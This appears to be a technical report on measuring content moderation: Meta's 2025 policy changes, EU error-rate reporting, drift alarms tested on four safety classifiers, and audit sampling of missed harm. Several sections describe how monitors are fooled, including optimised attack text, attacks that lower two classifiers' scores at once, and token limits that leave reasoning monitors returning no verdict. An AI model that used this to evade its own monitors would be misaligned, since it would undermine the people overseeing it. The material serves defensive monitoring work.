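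The first row draws on Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, which also reports that Meta took down less content overall. The other rows come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

Meta concludes that it made far fewer mistakes while the prevalence of most kinds of harm stayed about the same. It also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. This figure is close to a false positive rate. If people made 200 billion posts, 0.1% would be 200 million wrongful removals.

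Social Media Today points out that fewer mistakes could simply reflect less enforcement. Suppose a platform removes 100 million posts with a precision of 80%, then raises its threshold and removes 50 million with a precision of 90%. Mistakes fall by 75%, from 20 million to 5 million. But correct removals also fall, from 80 million to 45 million, so the platform leaves up 35 million harmful posts that it would have removed before.

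*Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a Danish government study by Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, cites a finding by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025 as a result of the January changes. That figure alone doesn't prove the critics right either, because it combines harmful posts that Meta now misses with harmless posts that it no longer removes.

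In April 2025 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, criticised the company for announcing the new policies hastily and without saying whether it had examined their effect on human rights. The Board wanted Meta to find out whether reducing automated detection would do more damage in some countries than in others, especially those in armed conflict. A global average for prevalence would not show these differences. According to Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2025), the Board also advised the company on extra review to reduce wrongful removals, and it was not asking for more removals in general.

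EFF, a digital rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many mistakes, some of which had reportedly censored LGBTQ+ content (EFF, 2025). It hoped Meta would relax its restrictions for everyone, not just on heated political topics in the United States.

### Several changes at once

A higher threshold alone should reduce removals and raise prevalence. Looser rules also reduce removals, but they lower measured prevalence because some posts no longer count as violations. When a company makes both changes, measured prevalence can stay level while users see more of the content that the old rules banned.

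For example, suppose 100 of every million views go to hate speech the platform failed to remove. New rules permit 40% of it, so the measured figure drops to 60. If a higher threshold also lets through more of what is still banned, the figure may climb back to 100. The platform would then report no change, even though the count under the old rules would be at least 140.

Meta also changed how it measured prevalence. It attributed most of the increases in the third quarter of 2025 to new training and procedures for reviewers, which affected how they labelled the samples. In March 2026 it said that its next reports would also use AI to help measure prevalence. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook roughly tripled, from 0.06–0.07% before the January 2025 change to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. However, labelling changed during that period, and Meta attributes the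 most recent part of the rise to real-world events.

The monitors also improved. Nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08% in 2026, which Meta attributes to large language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that a new system found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Good results in 2026 may therefore come from better classifiers, and are not evidence that the higher thresholds of 2025 did no harm.

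Meta could measure the effect of changing the threshold directly by applying the old and new thresholds to the same posts and having reviewers label a random sample of the posts whose outcomes differ. It already does something similar before launching a new system, when it runs the system in shadow deployment and has people check the results. It has not published such a comparison for the January 2025 change.

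### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish error rates for their automated moderation, overall and for each official language. Since July 2025, these platforms have had to use a common template. The first reports in this format cover the second half of 2025, and a second round followed in August 2026, according to *User languages and the Digital Services Act* (2026), a blog post by the moderation company Checkstep.

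Trujillo and colleagues collected the overall figures from the first round. Because accuracy, precision and recall are linked, they also reveal something about the test data. If p is the share of tested items that break the rules, misses make up p × (1 − recall) of all items and false flags make up p × recall × (1 − precision) / precision. Accuracy is one minus the sum of the two, so

p = (1 − accuracy) / [1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision].

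The last column applies this formula, assuming that each platform calculated all three figures on the same items.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | at most 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | at most 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
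| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 75% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | no possible value |

YouTube and Meta seem to have tested their systems on roughly all content, while TikTok apparently used a collection in which almost everything broke the rules. If the platform had already caught most of the posts in such a collection, recall will be high however much it misses elsewhere. Precision will also be high, because there are few harmless items to flag. Taken literally, TikTok's figures mean its system flagged around 60% of the harmless items in the test. So the table does not show that TikTok catches more harmful content than Facebook.

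YouTube's figures are another example of why accuracy is a poor measure when harm is rare. Its automated system classified 98.9% of items correctly but missed 99.85% of violations, unless the recall figure is a reporting error or uses an unusual definition. Snapchat's precision of 94% and recall of 95% imply an accuracy of at least 89%, but its reported accuracy is lower, so the three figures cannot all describe the same set of items. They may be averages over different groups.

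Comparing languages is harder still. Facebook and Instagram gave error rates for all 24 official languages, but X gave them for only seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest did neither. A rate for Denmark includes English posts by Danish users, so it can't be compared with Facebook's rate for Danish. The EU's rule assigns a post to the language of the violating part, so a German video with offending English subtitles counts as English, and a post in which only an image breaks the rules counts towards no language.

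Staffing is easier to compare. The Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati counted 21 Danish-speaking moderators per million Danish users at Snapchat, seven at TikTok, six on the team shared by Facebook and Instagram, three at YouTube and none at X. These figures measure how much human review is available, not its accuracy.

Facebook's earlier report, for the first half of 2025, shows why a low error rate in a small language may not be reassuring. Meta reversed 20.6% of its automated actions on Spanish posts but only 6.4% of those on Estonian posts. In the following half-year, it listed 2,961 Spanish-speaking moderators for Facebook and Instagram and three who spoke Estonian. The Estonian overturn rate could be low because the software makes fewer mistakes in Estonian, because Estonian users appeal less often, or because three moderators correct fewer of the mistakes.

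## Detecting drift from scores alone: a test on four safety classifiers

Reviewers can label only a small share of a platform's content, and their labels often come late. A monitor scores every item immediately, so a common substitute for labels is to track the scores and raise an alarm when their distribution changes. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested such alarms on four classifiers.

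### Comparing two sets of scores

The drift alarm stores a reference set of scores from a period when the classifier worked well, and compares it with the latest w scores. Let F_ref(x) be the share of reference scores at or below x, and F_w(x) the same share for the latest scores. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two:

D = max over x of |F_w(x) − F_ref(x)|.

Suppose a classifier gives only four different scores, and each set contains 100 of them.

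| Score | Reference | Latest | Reference, at or below | Latest, at or below | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70 | 50 | 70% | 50% | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 18 | 85% | 68% | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 95% | 88% | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 12 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The distance is 0.20. In a single comparison of two sets of 100, chance alone would produce a distance this large less than 5% of the time. But the drift alarm makes a new comparison after every item. At 5% per comparison, 20 independent comparisons would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Successive windows share most of their scores, so the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly than that, but it keeps growing as long as the checks continue.

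Leong sets the alarm threshold by running the alarm on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recording the largest distance in each, and taking the 97th percentile of those maxima. In one test this gave a threshold of 0.29, so a distance of 0.20 would not have raised an alarm. A threshold set this way controls false alarms only over streams about as long as the ones used to set it, which here had at most 500 prompts.

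### Testing by betting

A betting test can run indefinitely. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets, before each new score s, that it will be above the reference average μ. The result multiplies the money by

1 + λ × (s − μ),

where λ is the size of the bet. If nothing has changed, the bet is fair and the gambler has no way to get rich reliably. A theorem called Ville's inequality then says that the chance of the money ever reaching c times the starting amount is at most 1/c. For an alarm at 20 units that is 5%, the same limit as for the ratio in e-valuator's test.

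For example, suppose 10% of scores are 1 and the rest are 0, so μ = 0.1, and let λ = 1. A high score multiplies the money by 1.9 and a low one by 0.9, so the average multiplier is 1. If the share of high scores rises to 30%, the money grows by about 13% per item and reaches 20 units after about 25 items.

The guarantee depends on choosing each bet before seeing the score. One version of Leong's code, which produced none of the reported results, used the current score to choose the bet. In simulations without change, it raised false alarms in 40% of streams, compared with 0.7% after the correction. The guarantee also depends on having the correct reference average. Estimating it from 500 scores increased the false alarm rate from under 1% to between 1% and 4.5%.

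The betting test has the guarantee, but it detected changes more slowly than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarm. When both had the same 500 reference scores, the betting test took 36 prompts on average and the alarm took 28.

### The 800 runs

Leong tested two small classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 from one of five altered collections:

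- paraphrases of harmful requests
- requests in Singlish, a Singaporean variety of English
- long texts with a harmful passage inside
- real jailbreaks from public collections
- harmful requests with added text that a computer had optimised to fool a classifier.

The test used 20 random seeds and windows of 100 and 200 scores, for a total of 800 runs. A run counted as a detection only if the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without a change triggered no alarm.

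The alarm met both conditions in 694 runs, or 86.8%. With the smaller window, it went off about 40 prompts after the change on average. It went off at some point on every altered stream. The other 106 runs failed because of false alarms, either before the change or on the matching stream.

| Classifier | Unchanged streams with a false alarm | Delay: paraphrases | Delay: real jailbreaks | Delay: optimised text |
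|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.5% | 28 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 2.0% | 35 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 70 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 8.0% | 86 | 28 | 28 |

The two guard models reacted slowly to paraphrases and quickly to optimised text, while DeBERTa did the opposite. An operator therefore can't assume that an alarm tuned on one classifier will work as well on another.

The false alarm rates are per stream of 500 prompts. A service with a million prompts a day handles 2,000 such streams, so even a 2% rate would mean about 40 false alarms a day if the operator checked every score.

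Those rates were also measured with harmless prompts from only one dataset. When Leong added harmless prompts from other sources, including code, creative writing and longer conversations, DeBERTa's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Creative writing caused most of the increase, even though Leong had already excluded the 62% of creative prompts that DeBERTa wrongly scored as unsafe. Recalibrating the alarm on the mixed traffic lowered the false alarm rate to 2.6%.

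### How small a change the alarm can detect

These streams changed from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, but real attacks usually make up a tiny share of traffic. If a share m of the items comes from a new source and the rest stay the same, the new score distribution is (1 − m) × F_ref + m × G, where G is the new source's score distribution. Its distance from the reference is m times the distance between G and F_ref, so it cannot exceed m.

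In the running example, a rise from 100 to 500 harmful outputs per million gives m = 0.0004. The true distance is therefore at most 0.0004, far below the alarm threshold of 0.29, and distinguishing it from chance would take more than ten million scores. Counting flags would work much better, because the rise would add about 380 flags a day, while chance typically moves the daily count by about 33.

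Leong also simulated streams in which a small, steady share of prompts was altered. With a window of 100, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarm detected the change in at least 80% of streams only once altered prompts made up 20% of traffic. A cumulative-sum test, which adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate at 4%, after about 930 prompts. Even 4% is 400 times the running example's base rate. Leong could not establish how mixed harmless traffic affects the cumulative-sum test. Its false alarm rate rose to 100% in one run and hardly changed in another.

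### Changed scores and changed errors

Even a perfect drift alarm would detect a change in scores, not necessarily a change in accuracy. Leong makes this point about the benchmark, and an accident in the experiment illustrates it. The software cut every prompt to its first 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage entirely from 200 of the 300 prompts in the collection of long texts. The classifiers therefore read mostly harmless text in that collection, but the alarm still went off because long harmless text got different scores from short harmless prompts.

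Two invented changes to the running example show why a shift in the score distribution is an unreliable sign of new errors. In the first, new users write in a different style, and 30% of the harmless outputs move from a score of 0.1 to 0.3. The distribution shifts, but these outputs stay well below the threshold of 0.9, so the monitor makes no new errors. In the second, attackers find a wording that moves 50 harmful outputs from 0.95 to 0.1, while 50 harmless outputs happen to move from 0.1 to 0.95. The distribution stays the same, but the monitor makes 100 new errors.

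| | Distance D | Flags a day | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1,095 | 5% | 0.1% |
| New style of harmless text | 0.30 | 1,095 | 5% | 0.1% |
| New wording by attackers | 0 | 1,095 | 55% | 0.105% |

The first change raises an alarm even though both error rates stay the same. The second increases misses from 5 to 55 a day but leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, so no test based only on that distribution can detect it. The exact match just keeps the example simple. Without the 50 extra false flags, the daily flag count would drop to 1,045, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary daily variation.

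Something close to the second case happened in Leong's data. When 22 prompts altered to fool DeBERTa entered its traffic, it scored most of them near zero, like harmless prompts. Its drift alarm missed the change in 38 of 40 runs.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the first case from outside AI safety. A model predicted a range for each person's medical spending that should contain the true figure 90% of the time. After a simulated change in the population, the ranges contained the true figure more often than before, but a standard betting test still raised an alarm. A second test, which used only the inputs, also responded strongly. The paper's own test, which adjusts for mild changes in the inputs, raised no alarm, but it needs the true figures, which a safety monitor rarely gets.

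A classifier's confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy either. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the internal representations that a toxicity classifier reads, to simulate an update to the underlying language model. The area under its ROC curve fell from 0.85 to 0.50, the level of random guessing, while its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. A drift alarm might well detect that drop, but an operator could easily mistake it for a minor problem.

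The experiment is weaker evidence about real updates. Sahoo and colleagues describe the noise as about 2% of the representation's size. But their formula adds random noise of about that size to each of the representation's 896 numbers, so the whole representation changes by roughly 60% of its length. Real updates may also change representations less randomly.

### Alarms that estimate errors

Some newer methods are designed to react only to changes that matter. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) trains probes on a guard model's internal state to estimate the chance that each verdict is wrong under the operator's own policy. One probe handles "safe" verdicts, where the only possible error is a miss, and another handles "unsafe" verdicts, where the only possible error is a false alarm. The operator needs labelled examples to train the probes but not to run the drift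 alarm, which goes off when too many verdicts look doubtful.

Sandoval and Topcu tested their alarm by mixing ten categories of harm that the probes had not been trained on, one at a time, into traffic guarded by Llama Guard 3. The alarm detected all ten in every run, when the new material made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. For a large campaign, this is much better than waiting for user complaints, but the alarm is far too insensitive to detect an attack that makes up one ten-thousandth of traffic. The new material was also not written to fool the probes, and the alarm would miss any error that the probes fail to recognise.

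Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, use disagreement instead. They generate many slightly different versions of a model's final layer and raise an alarm when these disagree with the model more than they did on familiar data. For a model that predicts deaths in hospital, the method raised few false alarms over several years in which the patients changed but the model's accuracy hardly did. It also detected a harmful change when a model trained on younger adults was applied to older ones. With small samples, its detection rate varied widely between repetitions. On heart disease data from other hospitals, with 50 patients per test, the rate averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

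All of these methods replace missing labels with assumptions. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a small number of true labels because, they note, guarantees for purely label-free alarms require assumptions about the model's calibration that are difficult to validate. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) instead reproduce the observed change on old data whose labels they know and measure its effect on accuracy. This requires knowing whether the users changed or the software that prepares the data broke, since both can change the inputs in the same way. Leong's shortened prompts were a data-preparation fault.

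### Reweighting old labels after an alarm

After an alarm, an operator may need a new threshold before any new labels are available. One proposed solution is to reuse the old calibration set, giving more weight to examples that resemble the new traffic:

weight(x) = frequency of x in new traffic / frequency of x in old traffic.

If Spanish requests made up 10% of the old traffic and 30% of the new, each old Spanish example would count three times. This weighting can restore a conformal guarantee that was lost because the old and new data are no longer exchangeable, as long as the weights are correct and the same text still deserves the same label.

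Leong estimated the weights by training a simple classifier to tell old prompts from new ones. Its inputs were embeddings, the lists of 768 to 4,096 numbers that the safety classifiers use to represent each prompt. An old prompt that looks new gets a high weight, and Leong kept all weights between 0.1 and 10. For three of the four safety classifiers, the simple classifier separated old from new perfectly. Every old prompt then got the minimum weight of 0.1, which had the same effect as using no weights, and the software gave no sign of a problem.

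When each prompt's embedding contains more numbers than there are prompts, a simple rule can separate almost any two groups of prompts, even if they don't really differ. Leong checked this by randomly splitting unchanged prompts into two groups. With Text-Moderation's embeddings, the simple classifier told the groups apart 94% of the time on the prompts it had trained on, but did no better than chance on others. This can't fully explain the collapsed weights, because DeBERTa's embeddings are just as long and its weights did not collapse.

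Reducing the embeddings to the 32 directions in which they varied most fixed the weights for both guard models. The system gives each prompt a set of possible labels and abstains unless the set contains exactly one. Leong measured coverage, the share of sets that contain the right label, against a target of 90%. On real jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 directions, the weights collapsed again.

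High coverage may not be very useful here, because a system that always answered "safe or unsafe" would have 100% coverage without deciding anything. Leong did not measure how often the repaired system abstained, and measured the improvement in coverage only on the jailbreaks. The old labelled prompts were also all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so there were no old examples of harm to give more weight to.

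### Checking against a second classifier

An attack that lowers one classifier's score may leave another's unchanged. Leong ran an automated attack on DeBERTa with 100 harmful prompts, and 49 ended up with scores below 0.5. The attack had not targeted Llama Guard 3, whose scores differed enough from DeBERTa's to flag 37 of the 49 (76%). When Leong added random text of the same length instead, this comparison flagged only 6 of 49, so strange text alone does not explain the flags. Text-Moderation flagged 46 of the 49 attacks, even though it has the same architecture as DeBERTa.

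Checking for disagreement could produce many false alarms. Leong set the disagreement threshold so that 5% of inputs without an attack would exceed it. If ordinary prompts behaved the same way, a million of them a day would produce 50,000 false alarms. A general-purpose language model, gpt-4o-mini, did better as the second classifier. It flagged 41 of the 49 attacks and 7 of 1,000 harmless prompts, but would still produce about 7,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts at that rate.

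Disagreement is useful only when one classifier misses a harmful prompt and the other catches it. In a separate test, two language models both classified a set of harmful prompts as harmful, so the disagreement check flagged only 1 of 50. This did no harm because the first model would have blocked most of them anyway. But two classifiers also agree when they both miss a harmful prompt, and then nothing blocks it.

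An attacker who knows about the second classifier can try to lower both scores. When the attack had access to both models, both scores ended below 0.5 for 11 of 20 prompts. Some of these had scored low from the start, but the attack also succeeded on 6 of the 13 prompts that both models had initially classified as harmful. Both models were versions of the same classifier, so the result may not hold for two very different ones.

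### When the monitor gives no score

The last failure in Leong's study comes from token limits and can occur without drift or an attacker. Reasoning models used as monitors write hidden reasoning before they answer. An operator may limit the tokens per reply to save money, and the hidden reasoning counts towards that limit. With a limit of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned no valid score in 100 trials, because they used up the limit before writing an answer. With 500 tokens, each gave a valid score in at least 99 of 100 trials and separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly.

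Leong's software recorded an empty answer as a score of 1.0, the most harmful value. As a result, 12 of 31 language models in an early comparison appeared to score every prompt as dangerous. Software with the opposite default would let everything through, and the operator would see a monitor that never raised a flag.

A slightly higher limit could be more dangerous because the failure would be harder to notice. The o3 model needed 46 tokens to give a valid score half the time on simple harmless prompts, but 117 on harmful prompts with added attack text. At a limit of 80 tokens, Leong's fitted curve implies that over 99% of the harmless prompts would get a valid score, but only 13% of the harmful ones did in the experiment. If the software treated empty answers as safe, the monitor would seem to work on ordinary traffic while missing most of these attacks. Leong recommends treating an empty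 answer as a monitor failure, never as a verdict that the prompt is safe.

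## Audit sampling: how platforms measure what their classifiers miss

An operator cannot tell from scores alone how many harmful items a monitor lets through, so people have to read some of what it passed. An audit sample is a set of items that the operator draws by a known random rule and gives to careful reviewers to label. Meta and YouTube publish results from such samples. Chatbot operators can use the same methods, but the harm they look for can be far rarer.

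### What Meta and YouTube count

Both companies sample views instead of posts, so a post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one. Facebook (2019) explains that it samples this way because harmful content does damage by being seen. Reviewers label the sampled content, and the share that violates policy is the prevalence. A chatbot's reply usually has one reader, so sampling views is almost the same as sampling outputs.

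Prevalence differs from a miss rate because it includes posts that Facebook removed only after people had seen them and leaves out everything the company stopped in time. A prevalence of 0.1% could come from a monitor that stops 99% of the harm or from one that stops none.

Facebook also publishes a proactive rate, the share of removed posts that its software found before a user reported them. The rate for hate speech was over 97% in 2021, but Facebook (2021) points out that the rate does not measure what the company misses. If the software finds 97 hateful posts and users report three, the rate is 97% whether ten other hateful posts stay up or ten thousand.

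According to Meta, violent and graphic content made up 0.14–0.15% of views on Instagram in April–June 2026. Some harms are too rare to measure with the usual sampling method. Facebook's *An Update on How We Are Doing At Enforcing Our Community Standards* (2019) gave only an upper limit for terrorism and for child nudity and exploitation, with each accounting for fewer than three views in 10,000.

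YouTube's version is the violative view rate, which covers all its rules except those on spam. Google's *Transparency Report* puts it at 0.63–0.72% in the last quarter of 2017 and 0.08–0.09% in the last quarter of 2024. The rate fell by about half in a single quarter, from its 2021 level of 0.19–0.21% to 0.09–0.11%. Google says it keeps improving the method, so part of the long decline may come from changes in measurement.

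*YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) describes how YouTube draws the sample. A deliberately broad classifier scores videos, and YouTube divides views into five strata, four for ranges of scores and one for videos without a score. It draws about 4,000 random views a day across the strata, and trained reviewers judge the videos. The reviewers can consult senior colleagues and language specialists, and they have until 14 days after the quarter ends to correct mistakes.

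Barnett, a statistician at MIT, judged the method statistically sound. Google paid for his review, and he did not examine the data, the code, the classifier or the quality of the reviewers' decisions. His conclusion gives the rate as about 0.01%, but his table gives 0.17 to 0.20%. Sarang reports in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* that the accounting firm EY found that Meta had fairly stated its figures for the last quarter of 2021 and that its internal controls worked.

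### Why a uniform audit finds nothing

In the running example, the monitor misses 5 harmful outputs a day among the roughly 999,000 it does not flag. That is 0.0005%, less than a hundredth of YouTube's rate. If reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged outputs a day, they would find an average of 0.05 harmful ones (10,000 × 5 / 999,000), which means finding none on 19 days out of 20.

Finding nothing still limits how high the true rate can be. If a share p of the unflagged outputs is harmful, the chance that n random ones are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate compatible with zero finds, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

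(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 outputs, the limit is 3 in 10,000, which is 60 times the true rate. If the rate were at that limit, the monitor would miss about 300 harmful outputs a day while catching 95. So after reading 10,000 outputs, the reviewers could not rule out a miss rate of 76%, even though the true miss rate is 5%.

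Measuring the rate to within 50% would take about 3.2 million outputs, by the earlier formula n ≈ 4 / (r² × p). *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) gives a similar order of magnitude, about a million samples for an event with a probability of one in 100,000.

### Sampling more where harm is likely

A monitor that ranks items reasonably well gives most of its misses scores just below the threshold. Suppose 4 of the 5 daily misses are among the 10,000 outputs just below the threshold. If reviewers read 1,000 of those outputs a day, they can expect to find 0.4 misses a day, or 12 in 30 days. If they instead spread the same number of reviews evenly over all unflagged outputs, they could expect to find 0.15 in 30 days.

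These finds come from a deliberately skewed sample, so the operator has to weight them. If π_i is the chance that item i had of entering the sample, the estimate is

estimated number of misses = sum of 1 / π_i over all finds.

This method is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, published in 1952. Each output near the threshold had a one-in-ten chance of being selected, so each miss found there counts as ten. Finding twelve in 30 days gives an estimate of 120 misses, or 4 a day, with a range of about 2 to 7 a day from sampling error alone.

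The estimator is correct on average only if every item has some chance of being selected. If reviewers read only the band near the threshold, they learn nothing about harmful outputs with low scores, including those that were successfully disguised. Suppose attackers find a wording that produces 1,000 harmful outputs a day, all scoring near zero. Reviewers who read only the band would see none of them, but if they moved 200 of their 1,000 daily audits to a random sample of everything else, they could expect to find about six in 30 days.

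YouTube's separate group for videos without a score serves a similar purpose. An operator can do the same by sampling from the service's own list of traffic instead of the monitor's log. Such an audit could have revealed that Anthropic's classifiers were not running on its contractors' chats.

### How to divide the effort

The standard rule for dividing a fixed number of audits is Neyman allocation, which gives the most precise estimate of the total. In the notation of *TS-Neyman* (2026), group h contains N_h items and its labels have a standard deviation S_h. Its share of the n audits is

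n_h = n × N_h × S_h / Σ (N_j × S_j), with S_h = √(p_h × (1 − p_h)),

where p_h is the harmful share of the group. Large groups get more audits, and so do groups whose labels vary more.

The next table compares four ways to divide 1,000 audits a day for 30 days. The true number of misses is 5 a day, and the last column shows the standard error of the estimate of that number.

| Division | Near the threshold | Everything else | Expected finds | Standard error |
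|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10 | 990 | 0.15 | 13 |
| Band only | 1,000 | 0 | 12 | no estimate for the rest |
| Mostly band | 800 | 200 | 9.6 | 13 |
| Neyman | 167 | 833 | 2 | 7 |

Neyman's rule puts most of the audits outside the band. Reviewers will almost certainly find nothing there, but a single find would represent more than a thousand misses, so this group contributes most of the uncertainty. Even so, a standard error of 7 is too large to measure a true value of 5. An operator with this budget can learn a lot about the band but cannot get a precise overall miss rate. The 800–200 split is better for collecting examples and noticing changes, and it still guards against a large failure at low scores.

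Where violations are more common, the same rule works well. In Barnett's illustration of YouTube's method, the lowest-risk group contains 80% of views and gets 52% of the sample, while the highest-risk group contains 1% of views and gets 6%. With a sample of 4,000 views, the standard error of one day's rate is 0.054 percentage points, compared with 0.071 for a simple random sample of the same size. A simple random sample would need nearly 7,000 views to match that precision. Using nine groups instead of five would reduce the error by only another 4%.

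Neyman allocation requires the harmful share of each group, which is what the audit is meant to measure, so *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) treats it as an ideal that nobody can carry out exactly. Estimating the shares from a small pilot audit is risky. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites work in which noise in the pilot made the allocation worse than an equal split. Relying on an automatic scorer's confidence can also go wrong. In a test described in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), the scorer's confidence was so high for one group that the rule cut that group from 25 human labels to five, although the group still contributed substantial uncertainty.

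YouTube updates its division every day using the violation rates of the previous 90 days. Barnett suggested considering a shorter period, such as 30 days, because a 90-day average reacts slowly when rates change fast.

### Pinterest's daily sample

Pinterest, an image-sharing site, gives each item its own chance of selection instead of sorting items into groups. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that the company has run daily for more than a year. An item's chance of selection is proportional to

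views^ν × (score^γ + ε),

where the score comes from the site's safety classifiers, and the operator chooses the exponents ν and γ and a small constant ε. When both exponents are 1, doubling an item's views doubles its chance, and so, very nearly, does doubling its score. The estimate weights each find by the inverse of that chance. In three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violating items as samples of the same size drawn by views alone.

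The constant ε ensures that items with a score of zero can still be sampled. In Dobi and colleagues' published simulation, ε is one millionth, so an item that scores zero is a million times less likely to be sampled than an equally popular item that scores 1. If reviewers found harm in such an item, it could dominate the estimate. Pinterest's dashboards therefore show an effective sample size, which falls when a few items have most of the weight.

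At Pinterest, a language model labels the sample, typically 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy area. On items that policy experts had labelled, its accuracy was within about 3% of human reviewers' accuracy. For rare harms, though, the model's false positive rate matters more than its accuracy, and Pinterest keeps such figures confidential.

Pinterest's system alerts an employee when the weekly average moves by more than the smallest change the sample can reliably detect. That change was 5 to 6.5% of the average level in the three areas. Detecting a 5% change takes around 900 violating items in each day's sample, according to Dobi and colleagues' planning formula. A chatbot operator with five misses a day could not reach that precision. At Pinterest, differences in labelling and in the mix of topics often cause more of the day-to-day variation than sampling error does.

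### When reviewers make mistakes

If reviewers wrongly label one harmless output in 1,000 as harmful, the uniform audit of 10,000 outputs would produce ten false finds and 0.05 true ones. The audit near the threshold, which covers 30,000 outputs over 30 days, would produce 30 false finds and 12 true ones.

If an operator knows the reviewers' error rates, a formula from 1978 can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models. With r for the share of harmful items that reviewers recognise and f for the share of harmless items they mislabel,

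true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f).

Near the threshold, the measured rate is 42 in 30,000, or 0.14%. If r is 100% and f is 0.1%, the corrected rate is 0.04%, which matches the true rate. But the true rate would be zero if f were 0.14%, and 0.09% if f were 0.05%. Measuring f to within a tenth of its value would take about 400,000 harmless outputs.

The formula can give a negative rate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers, an error rate of 3.2%, so the researchers reported any measured rate below 3.2% as zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that a single correction can also mislead when error rates differ between kinds of items. Harmless outputs near the threshold look more like harmful ones than ordinary traffic does, so reviewers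 probably mislabel them more often.

Double review is usually a better remedy when harms are rare. A second reviewer, who doesn't know the first one's verdict, reads all 42 finds. This would remove nearly all 30 false finds if the two reviewers made mistakes independently, but borderline outputs are likely to mislead both. If the second reviewer repeated a fifth of the mistakes, six false finds would remain alongside the 12 true ones. The second reviewer also needs to read some outputs that the first one called harmless, to find harm that the first one missed.

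Some items have no clear answer even after discussion. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two researchers separately labelled 240 replies to attacks as safe, ambiguous or harmful, and then settled their disagreements. Only 132 replies ended up with a clear label, and Llama Guard matched the researchers on 102 of these (77%). The set deliberately included many replies on which automatic judges had disagreed, so agreement on ordinary traffic should be higher, but an audit near the threshold also concentrates on difficult cases.

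Measured prevalence can rise simply because reviewers get better at identifying violations. In *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), Meta attributed a rise in violent content on Facebook to better training. At the end of 2025, measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta again attributed the rise to improved reviewer training and procedures. To separate this effect from a real increase, an operator can have reviewers label the same batch of old items under both the old and the new procedures.

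### Turning audits into alarms

An audit that runs every day can raise an alarm when errors increase. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, compare two confidence bounds. The operator first labels a reference set and calculates an upper bound on the normal error rate. As new labels arrive, the operator updates a lower bound on the current error rate, and the alarm goes off when

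lower bound on current rate > upper bound on normal rate + tolerated increase.

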